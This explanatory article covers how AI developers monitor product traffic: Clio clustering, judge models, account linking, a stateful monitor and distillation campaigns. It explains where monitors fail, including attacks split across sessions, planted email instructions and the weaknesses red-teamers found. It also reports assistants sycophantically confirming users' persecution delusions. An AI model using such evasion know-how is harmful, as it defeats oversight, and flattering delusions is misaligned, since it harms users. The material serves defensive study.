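In all four cases, users or testers noticed a problem before any automatic measure identified the fault. Anthropic says that users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults in Claude Code. Yet in both Anthropic cases, complaints arrived for weeks before the company could act on them. A complaint that Claude "got worse" could reflect any of several faults or normal variation in its responses, and the number of complaints also rises with publicity.

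Complaints are much more useful if each one records the product version, settings and server that produced the answer. Suppose a company receives 400 complaints a day, eight of them from a slice with 2% of the traffic, such as one server. A fault in that slice quadruples its complaints to 32. The total rises by only 24, which is close to the normal daily variation of about 20. But the slice now produces complaints at four times the rate of the rest of the traffic, by the same calculation that gave 78 for the goblins. Publicity affects this ratio less than it affects the total, because it tends to raise complaints everywhere.

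Records like these also let a team rule out causes quickly. When a user sent Cherny the identifiers of several bad sessions, Cherny could see that every request had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused the problems. Staff could read those conversations only because the user had reported them.

Complaints, however, depend on someone watching. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but in an automated process they may not notice it until three tasks later. A count such as reads per edit would cover automated sessions too. A program can calculate it from the list of tools the agent used, so nobody has to read the customer's code or conversation.

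## Searching traffic for problems nobody has named

The measures that might have helped in those four cases all require someone to have first thought of what to count, such as mentions of goblins or files read per edit. Anomaly review looks for problems nobody has named yet, and developers have published two ways of doing it. In one, similar conversations are grouped and an analyst looks through the groups. In the other, a judge model reads conversations and answers an open question, such as whether the assistant did anything wrong.

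### From 100,000 conversations to a list of groups

The best-documented grouping tool is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues announced in December 2024 and Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The steps and models below are those of 2024.

Suppose a company runs such a tool on a week's sample of 100,000 conversations. In 180 of them, from 150 accounts, the user asks the product to write a reference from a made-up landlord. The company has no rule about rental references, and no judge model checks for them.

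In the first step, extraction, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku, in Anthropic's case) answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked the assistant to do. It answers in English, in at most two sentences, and is told to leave out names and other identifying details. Anthropic calls each extracted attribute a facet. A program can work out simple facets, such as the number of turns, without a model.

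| Conversation | Extracted summary |
|---|---|
| "I'm Ana Duarte. Write a reference from my last landlord. I never had one, so make him up." | The user asked for a reference from an invented landlord. |
| The same request in Turkish, from someone else | The user asked for a letter from a landlord who does not exist. |
| "My landlord hasn't fixed the boiler since March. Help me complain." | The user asked for help with a complaint about a repair. |
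| "My ex-wife has moved. Help me find her. She's going to pay for this." | The user asked for help finding a former partner and made a threat. |

Next, an embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. The Turkish request ends up close to Ana's because the tool embeds the summary rather than the conversation. The choice of question therefore strongly affects which conversations are placed together. If the company had asked about the user's tone, polite requests for fake references would have ended up beside polite requests for recipes.

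An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* points, assigns each summary to the nearest point, and moves each point to the average of its summaries. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Each round reduces, or at least does not increase, the total squared distance

Σ‖*x* − *μ*‖²

where *x* is a summary's list of numbers, *μ* is the centre of its cluster, and the sum runs over all summaries. With *k* = 1,000, the average cluster here holds 100 conversations. Anthropic keeps its own values of *k* secret because they would show how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

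Suppose the 180 requests for fake references form one cluster. The threat against the ex-wife resembles nothing else in the sample, but k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster. It puts the threat in the nearest one, with 399 requests for help tracing old schoolfriends and relatives.

A larger model names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 most similar ones from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries keep the name specific. Without them, the model might call a cluster "Write letters about renting" instead of "Write references from invented landlords".

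To protect privacy, the tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts before the clusters are named. If the company required 50 conversations from 30 accounts, the landlord cluster would easily pass. After the naming, another model grades each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the tool removes descriptions graded below 3.

Nobody wants to read a list of 1,000 clusters, so the last step arranges them in a hierarchy. A model proposes broader categories, assigns each cluster to one of them, and then renames the categories to fit their contents. With *L* levels, the number of clusters shrinks from one level to the next by the factor

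(*n*top ÷ *n*base)^(1 ÷ (*L* − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, ten top categories and three levels, the ratio between levels is (10 ÷ 1,000)^½, or 0.1, so the middle level has 100 categories. An analyst opens "Housing and household matters", then "Letters and documents for tenants", and finds a cluster about landlords who don't exist. Now that the team can name the problem, it can write instructions for a judge model and track the problem's rate from week to week.

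All this costs little. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, of which $45 went on the summaries.

### How well the groups match the conversations

The researchers checked each stage by hand. Reviewers accepted 96% of 200 summaries, and most errors came from long conversations where the summary left out some topics. They also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

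To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy dropped to 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the test data, because Claude wrote evasively about these subjects and some of the topics overlapped.

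These figures show that Clio can sort conversations into known topics, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. The researchers supplied the topics, and each made up about 5% of the data. The fake references make up 0.18% of the invented batch, so they are about 28 times rarer than each of those topics. In a separate run, Clio devised its own top categories and put many of the questions about geopolitics into one for explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems, where an analyst searching for propaganda would probably not look.

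In the privacy test, a grading model checked each stage for private information. It found some in about 10% of raw conversations, in 1.5% of the summaries and in none of the cluster descriptions. The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in its text but 25,000 in its table of runs.

### Three uses in safety work

Anthropic's safety staff use a version of Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the privacy grading. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that staff can link this version's results to individual accounts, and that only a few of them are allowed to see those results.

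The first use was to find coordinated accounts. In late September 2024, Clio produced a large cluster of requests on the same topic from the search-engine keyword network mentioned earlier. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together, and removed them. Another cluster came from accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and other traffic led staff to people reselling access to Claude. Several of these groups varied their text enough that a search for matching strings would have missed them, but Clio clustered their requests because the meanings were similar.

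Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so the method's precision is unknown. Anthropic did not use clusters to ban accounts automatically, which limits the damage from a false positive.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, and it clustered a large sample of conversations in which the model did so. Before that year's US elections, it used a model to select conversations related to American politics or voting, then grouped them with Clio. Filtering first makes a rare subject easier to examine. If 1% of 100,000 conversations concern an election, they might fill ten clusters in a general run, but clustering those 1,000 separately can show much finer distinctions.

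Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already forbade. For the computer-use launch, the researchers say Clio helped them refine their safeguards, but they don't describe any harm it revealed. The published cases are therefore better evidence that clustering finds unexpected examples of known problems than that it finds unknown problems.

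The third use was to check Anthropic's classifiers against a model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. Across 500,000 conversations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71 when averaged by cluster. The cases where they disagreed were more useful. For example, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play without ethical limits. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless, because Claude may not have agreed to the request.

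### What Anthropic advises now

By 2026 Anthropic had shifted its focus from mainly topics to behaviour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio's method with newer Claude models to study 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs or hand over their moral judgements or personal decisions.

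Questions of this kind are harder to answer reliably. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers who use the tool that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to topics. The tests behind those figures did not validate judgements about a model's conduct or a user's feelings.

The guidance also describes how a leading question can produce false findings. If asked what the assistant did wrong, the model will name a fault in every conversation, however good the answer was. In a sample of 100,000 conversations with 1,000 real faults, it would name 99,000 spurious ones. Many of these would be alike, so they would form large and convincing clusters. Anthropic recommends offering "nothing notable" as an answer, or clustering only the conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

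The naming instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps analysts notice real harm, but it also makes minor problems sound serious. Anthropic gives the example of ordinary legal guidance labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

Cluster sizes are a poor measure of prevalence. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, because the model words its summaries differently each time. The landlord requests might form one cluster of 180 this week and two of 90 next week, and an analyst might think the problem had halved. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. To measure rates, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the clusters to see what each category contains.

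Mistakes are hard to notice when researchers see only the clusters. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can misrepresent conversations and that nobody can check the result against the originals. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. A safety team with permission to read some of the conversations can check its results against them more quickly.

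### The dispute over privacy

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) also challenges Anthropic's privacy claims. The researchers built their own copy of Clio and tested whether an outsider able to add conversations to the data could learn a particular user's illness from the published clusters. The users and their medical conversations were synthetic, and the outsider knew each user's age, gender and one symptom.

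The attack named an illness for 65% of users when Qwen models ran the copy, and it was almost always right. With Claude models, it named one for only 17% but was always right. Larger samples gave more protection. Among 100,000 conversations, the attack succeeded for about 2% of users with Claude models, even when the outsider knew five symptoms. The researchers left Clio's final privacy grading out of these runs, tested it separately and found it unreliable.

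Annamalai and colleagues say that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and listed improvements it was exploring. In 2026 Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify users from real published clusters, and they identified none. The audit doesn't refute the attack, because it assumed a different attacker, one who works only from published results. Anthropic considers adding conversations possible but far too difficult for the likely reward, partly because it announces the dates of a sample only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn the dates in advance. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, because the specialists linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

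A mathematical guarantee would settle more than either test. *Urania* (2025) presents a method of summarising conversations with differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the results. In the basic form of this guarantee, for any possible result,

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies the method to real requests for Nano Banana, Google's image generator.

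This guarantee has a drawback for safety work, because it prevents a report from reliably revealing one dangerous person. If ε is 1 and a warning would appear in 1% of runs without a certain conversation, adding that conversation can raise the rate to at most 2.7%, even if the conversation describes a planned murder. This is presumably why Anthropic keeps a separate version for safety, which uses access controls instead of the minimum sizes.

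### Asking a judge what went wrong

OpenAI's method starts with single conversations and groups them only at the end. Sheahan describes four steps:

1. Judge models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. They use only conversations from people whose settings allow it.
2. For each of these, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change. It quotes its evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user.
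3. The judge scores the severity of each fault from 0 (none) to 7.
4. Models cluster and summarise the faults to show which ones recur.

Nobody gives the judges a list of faults to look for. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether it should delete some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, with no confirmation or backup, and the user reported losing all their data. The code worked as designed, so checking the code alone would probably not have revealed the problem. The user's reaction showed that the assistant should have asked first.

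In another case, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages by asking whether the user wanted it to go on, instead of taking the next step. The user eventually told it to stop. One such question is polite, so a check on any single turn would have had no good reason to flag it, but a judge that reads the whole conversation can detect the repetition.

Conversations in which the mood fell were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Searching only these conversations would reduce the reading but could still miss most violations. OpenAI doesn't publish the underlying rates, but suppose the mood falls in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The search would then cover 200 violations and miss 900, more than four-fifths of the total. To find 200 violations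 in a random sample, the judges would have to read about 18,000 conversations, so searching by mood would save them almost half the reading.

To check the method, OpenAI compared the judges' findings for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges flagged more tone problems in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o but fewer untrue statements, which matched users' complaints and OpenAI's own release notes. The judges had no list of these differences, so the match is good evidence that the method detects real changes, but weaker evidence that it finds faults users haven't already complained about.

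### How accurate the judges are

Both methods depend on a model's reading of a conversation. Developers have measured that reading in several ways.

| Judge | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (2024) | Rate how concerning a conversation is, from 1 to 5 | Rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of 200 conversations | Tamkin and colleagues |
| Claude (2024) | Recognise private information | 98% correct on 1,237 examples | Tamkin and colleagues |
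| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Discard irrelevant conversations before a closer reading | Keeps almost 90% of those that matter | Sharma and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe | Over 95% within one level of the human rating | Sharma and colleagues |
| OpenAI o1, o3 and GPT-5 | Find faults and score their severity | GPT-5 best, o1 worst, against expert labels | Sheahan |

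Agreement to within one level is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. On a four-level scale, a judge that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues found severe distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's delusions, in 0.076% of conversations. If the judge wrongly gave that rating to just 0.05% of harmless conversations, about two thirds of those cases would be false, and agreement to within one level can't rule that out. The researchers did find one systematic error. When they asked for users who treated the AI as an authority, the judge also returned users who ordered the AI to call them "Master".

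OpenAI's comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The test set contained a larger share of problem conversations than real traffic does, which makes precision look better. The fake-review judge in the first worked example has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%, which gives an F1 score of 0.53. On a test set in which half the conversations contain fake reviews, the same judge would have a precision of 98.5% and an F1 score of 0.88. The ranking of OpenAI's three judges is still informative because their scores come from the same test set.

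Sheahan concludes that detection should keep improving as models become more capable, and notes that o1, released about a year earlier, was not good enough for this work. The trend is encouraging, but the test measured how well better judges found a fixed set of faults, and more capable models may also make mistakes that are harder to see.

A judge may also share the faults of the model it is checking. If GPT-5 has wrongly learned that two medicines are safe together, it may give that advice as an assistant and rate it as acceptable as a judge. The OpenAI test used GPT-5 both as a judge and as a source of answers, and Sheahan does not report measuring this problem separately. Some evidence that it occurs comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used synthetic prompts to test a preference model, which scores answers during training. Although developers had trained the model to favour helpful,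 honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer more likely to distort a user's beliefs or decisions.

A team can look for shared blind spots by having people, or a model from another developer, reread a random sample of the conversations the first judge passed. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text. User reactions also help because they come from outside the model, as when the person who ran the Excel macro knew the data had gone, however a judge rated the code.

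### Harm that users enjoy

A search for conversations in which users' mood falls will miss potentially harmful conversations that make users happy. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. In one cluster of conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and kept agreeing as they returned with new evidence. Most users who showed signs of having acted on such beliefs expressed no regret. The ratings that made OpenAI's sycophantic update look good had the same weakness.

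Sheahan reports that OpenAI's judges sometimes found faults that users had apparently not noticed, so the method doesn't depend entirely on complaints. But some of those finds involved luck. In one, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because it misattributed the distress in the message to the user, and it then identified the possible scam. Sheahan calls this a "fortunate catch".

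OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations and does not optimise for it. If it trained models on mood, their worst conversations could become the least likely to reach the judge. To cover pleasant conversations too, a team can give the same judge a uniform sample or a sample of conversations with a thumbs-up.

Sharma and colleagues instead started from a definition of the harm and had models screen all 1.5 million conversations for it, whatever the user's mood. They then clustered the conversations that the judge rated moderate or severe, so they had to name the broad harm in advance but not the forms it takes. For distortion of reality, this produced 132 clusters from 7,200 conversations, enough to separate stories of persecution from claims to be a prophet. In a general clustering, these conversations would be about one in 200 and could easily be missed among ordinary talk about work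 and family.

The researchers also applied their definition to about a year of older conversations with user feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared to rise over that period, especially after May 2025, but they could not tell whether the models had changed or a different group of people had started giving feedback.

### The single severe case

The conversation with the man who threatened his ex-wife is still grouped with those of people looking for old friends, because k-means did not give it its own cluster. If it had, a safety run would have kept that cluster, but a research run with minimum cluster sizes would have removed it.

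The naming model sees 50 of the cluster's 400 summaries, so the summary of a single concerning conversation has only a 12.5% chance of being included. Even if it is, the model is instructed to describe most of the summaries rather than one or two. Concern scores don't help if the analyst looks at averages, because a cluster with 399 conversations rated 1 and one rated 5 has an average of 1.01.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using Clio alongside other methods. A simple addition is to list the highest-scoring conversations individually, whatever their cluster. But if the judge wrongly gives the top score to one harmless conversation in 1,000, the list for this batch will contain about 100 harmless conversations and the one threat.

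OpenAI's judges score each fault separately, so a fault scored 7 can stand out even if there are no others like it. But the conversation must first reach a judge, and one in which the user calmly gets what he asked for may be missed because it shows no fall in his mood. The final clustering could still hide a lone fault unless someone reads the most severe faults first.

### Unusual conversations and harmful ones

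Clustering shows which conversations are alike and how a group differs from the rest of the traffic, but an analyst cannot tell from this alone whether anything is wrong.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 300 pupils ask about the same poem in one evening | Many accounts produce spam on one topic |
| Common | People ask for help with code | An assistant agrees with people who are mistaken |

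The pupils and the spammers look very similar in the data, since both are groups of accounts asking for nearly the same thing at about the same time. To tell them apart, an analyst has to find out what the text is for, and the answer may not be in the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio can't establish a user's intentions. Their election runs also produced many clusters of people who just wanted to understand the political system.

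A difference from the average can also be harmless. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were about elder care more often than conversations in other languages. A program that flagged every such difference would raise false alarms about these conversations.

Common harm is harder to find because it doesn't stand out. If an assistant has agreed with mistaken users since launch, that behaviour is part of the baseline, so no new cluster appears and no rate changes. A judge model can still flag the problem, provided it reads ordinary conversations as well as strange ones and compares each answer with a standard rather than with other answers.

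## Linking requests and accounts to find misuse that is spread out

Clio first found the search-engine keyword network as a cluster of similar requests. Anthropic's staff still had to establish that the accounts belonged together, which is often the hard part. Sixty requests for a cheerful comment about the same mayoral candidate may come from one campaign office or from sixty supporters. No single request shows which, but a team that can link the requests can combine the evidence from all of them.

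### How weak signs add up

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a request belongs to a misuse campaign, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the request is ordinary. Suppose one request in a million belongs to a campaign of fake political comments, and accounts less than a month old send 60% of campaign requests but 40% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio for a new account is then 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. A new account therefore raises the odds that a request belongs to the campaign from 1 in a million to 1.5 in a million, which is still far too low to show misuse.

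Now suppose the team has linked 40 requests from 40 accounts, all of them new. If the 40 signs are independent, their ratios multiply to 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. If the odds of a campaign were again one in a million beforehand, they are now about 11 to 1 in favour, a probability of 92%.

This result collapses quickly if an assumption is wrong.

| Situation | Multiplier | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 correct, independent links | 1.5⁴⁰ | 11 to 1 for |
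| Ten of the 40 requests come from unrelated people | 1.5³⁰ | 5 to 1 against |
| The true ratio is 1.3 | 1.3⁴⁰ | 28 to 1 against |
| Eight groups of five, with one shared cause in each group | 1.5⁸ | 39,000 to 1 against |
| One cause for all 40 | 1.5 | 670,000 to 1 against |

The accounts in the last row could belong to a school class. If a teacher had 40 pupils sign up in the same week, their accounts are all new for the same reason, so together they are no more suspicious than one new account.

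The calculation also has to include requests that look innocent. A request from an old account has a ratio of 40 ÷ 60, which exactly cancels one from a new account. On average, 40 requests from a real campaign would include 24 from new accounts and 16 from old ones. That leaves a net eight signs of a campaign, with the odds still 39,000 to 1 against one. The team would need about 200 such requests to reach odds of 11 to 1 in favour.

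The team also cannot count the same sign twice. If it found the group by searching millions of accounts for clusters of new ones, the accounts' newness is no longer evidence of a campaign, because such a search would turn up some groups by chance. Measuring how often past groups with a given score turned out to be campaigns is safer than multiplying ratios and trusting the result.

### What connects two accounts

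Developers link accounts by comparing their requests, timing, payment methods and infrastructure, such as network addresses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes using all four against companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a common and legitimate method, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for it without permission. In one group of accounts, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

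It also gives an approximate example of a prompt from these campaigns, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might write the same prompt. Anthropic sees a sign of copying when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation. People copy popular prompts from websites, office workers start at the same hour, families share a bank card, and a university may put thousands of students behind a few network addresses. Even a rare coincidence becomes common when a program compares every account with every other. With 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 shares a network address, the program makes 500,000 false links. If the program also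 requires a matching payment method, and one unrelated pair in 10,000 shares one, only 50 false links remain. This calculation assumes that the two matches are independent, which isn't true of a family that shares both a home network and a bank card.

One false link can also lead to others. If a student shares an address with a scammer and a payment card with her parents, a program that follows every link puts the parents in the scammer's network. The company may then read the family's conversations or close their accounts, although none of them did anything wrong.

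An account can be correctly linked to misuse even when its owner isn't responsible. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains that resellers who provide access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. If Anthropic cuts off such an account, it also cuts off the victim.

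### A monitor that remembers other conversations

Brown and colleagues designed their stateful monitor to combine weak signs while the product is serving requests. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system computes an embedding of the conversation.
3. It compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier conversations. It then adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
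4. Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations without duplicates. The system adds up the highest few scores and checks that each of them is reasonably high, so several moderate scores can trigger a review.
5. If the cluster passes this test, or the current request is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, a second judge reads it together with the cluster's most suspicious conversations and decides whether to refuse.

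The second judge is instructed to treat similar steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. This fits the arithmetic above, since repeated requests in one session often have a single cause. Removing duplicates helps for the same reason.

Comparing a new request with cluster centres reduces computation. With 100,000 earlier conversations in 1,000 clusters, the system makes 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. Regrouping everything for each request, as an overnight clustering tool would, could take 10 billion comparisons. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of clusters. About 99% of requests have negligible extra delay because the second judge reads so few of them.

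To test the monitor, the researchers built an AI system that divides a hacking exercise among several agents, none of which is given the overall goal. They compared the standard monitor with one that added the memory. Both used GPT-4.1 mini and the same safety instructions. In a first comparison, the standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed in one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several.

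The researchers then hid 50 of the divided attacks in ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic, and repeated this five times with different traffic.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

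The memory clearly helps, but the gain is moderate. An attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so the rest may still have gone through. It is not clear why the standard monitor did so much better here than in the first comparison.

The stateful monitor also reduced the measured delay in detecting attacks. At a more sensitive setting, with 100 ordinary conversations per harmful one, it detected 85.0% of attacks with a delay of 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 68.3% and 37.2 steps for the standard monitor. Part of this reduction arises because the researchers counted the full length of each missed attack as its delay, so a monitor that misses fewer attacks gets a shorter delay even if it is no quicker on the others. At this setting, the stateful monitor wrongly refused 4.30% of ordinary conversations, while the standard one had to refuse 9.01% to detect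 as many attacks.

Those error rates are far too high for a large product. Even 1.47% is about 30 times the rate at which Anthropic's newer weapons check flagged live traffic. Real campaigns are also much rarer than one conversation in 100, and Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows very large. A company could set a much stricter threshold, but the published results don't show how many attacks the monitor would catch at that level. It could instead use the monitor only to choose conversations for review.

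Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities and found two weaknesses. Related requests were sometimes split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor so that it checks several related clusters and gives the second judge only the most suspicious evidence.

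In the exercise, the memory also helped against ordinary attempts to get round a model's refusals, although the researchers had not designed it for this. Attackers tend to repeat variations of the same attempt, even after changing identities. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but extra text within a single conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens.

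### More context doesn't always help

A harmful task can also be spread over many requests in a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well monitors detect this and whether they flag it at a useful time. The benchmark doesn't test links between accounts, but it shows how a monitor's view of a conversation affects its judgement.

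The dataset contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user divides a harmful goal into requests that look innocent. In others, the user is honest, but the agent follows a malicious instruction in an email or web page it reads. For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a "harm window" that runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. A flag before the window may interrupt legitimate work, and a flag after it comes too late to stop the harm.

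They compared 17 monitor configurations. The results below are for four that used the model Gemma 4, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided task: flagged | Divided task: first flag in window | Planted instruction: flagged | Planted instruction: first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest action, read alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
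| Whole conversation, judged for intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | Over the 10% limit | Over the 10% limit |
| Whole conversation, judged by the latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has quoted | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The second and third monitors read the same text, so their results differ because the researchers asked them to judge different things. The monitor that judged the conversation's intent found nearly all the divided tasks but usually flagged them too early. It was useless for detecting planted instructions because it wrongly flagged at least 63% of harmless transcripts at any threshold. A malicious email is in the transcript whether or not the agent obeys it, so a monitor has to look at what the agent does.

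Pramod and colleagues looked at some of the early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Flagging such steps is a serious fault in an inline check but matters much less in bulk review.

Refused requests can also help reveal misuse spread across accounts. In one test, the agent declined the harmful request, but the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models. The researchers count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. The flags might still be useful to a team looking for a campaign, since twenty accounts that try the same forbidden request are worth linking even if the model refused every time.

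The data are synthetic, which limits how far these figures apply to real traffic. Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' messages and made up the results of their tool calls, so the conversations are probably more alike than real ones. Another language model marked where the harm began in the divided tasks, and in a check on 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The researchers also chose the best thresholds using the same transcripts they scored. With thresholds set on separate data, the share of divided tasks flagged within the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. They warn that good results on the benchmark do not show that a method would work against a determined adversary.

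### Campaigns that showed up across accounts

Real campaigns have looked much like these simulations. Brown and colleagues describe a case from a November 2025 Anthropic report, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets around the world and divided the work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

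The largest published cases concern the copying of Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

In its September report, Anthropic described further campaigns and attributed them to seven Chinese companies. Its figures for four of them allow a rough estimate of how much each account was used.

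| Company and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

A limit on requests per account might have caught Alibaba's accounts but would have missed Moonshot's. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was passing its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. The requests were therefore real questions from real people, and little about any one of them would have looked wrong.

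These cases also show that a correct link can easily lead to a wrong conclusion. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access through the same resellers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A shared network address would link all this traffic to the reseller without showing which company, if any, was behind a given request. Anthropic says it also relied on request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

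It is harder to tell how quickly Anthropic noticed the misuse, because it gives start and end dates for some of the traffic but usually not the date of detection. It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign produced over 13 million exchanges by Anthropic's count. Alibaba's produced over 151 million between May and July. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. The reports also do not make clear how much automatic linking contributed to detection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources.

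Outsiders can verify very little of this. They can check when the companies released their models, but only Anthropic has the account lists, network addresses and metadata that support its attributions. Anthropic says unnamed industry partners corroborated some of the February cases. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. This makes the general accusation more credible but doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

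All these accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it was published. Their silence doesn't confirm the claims, and the exact figures still come from only one company.

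In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the measures as control over how Claude's reasoning moves between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, and penalties for persistent abusers, including bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

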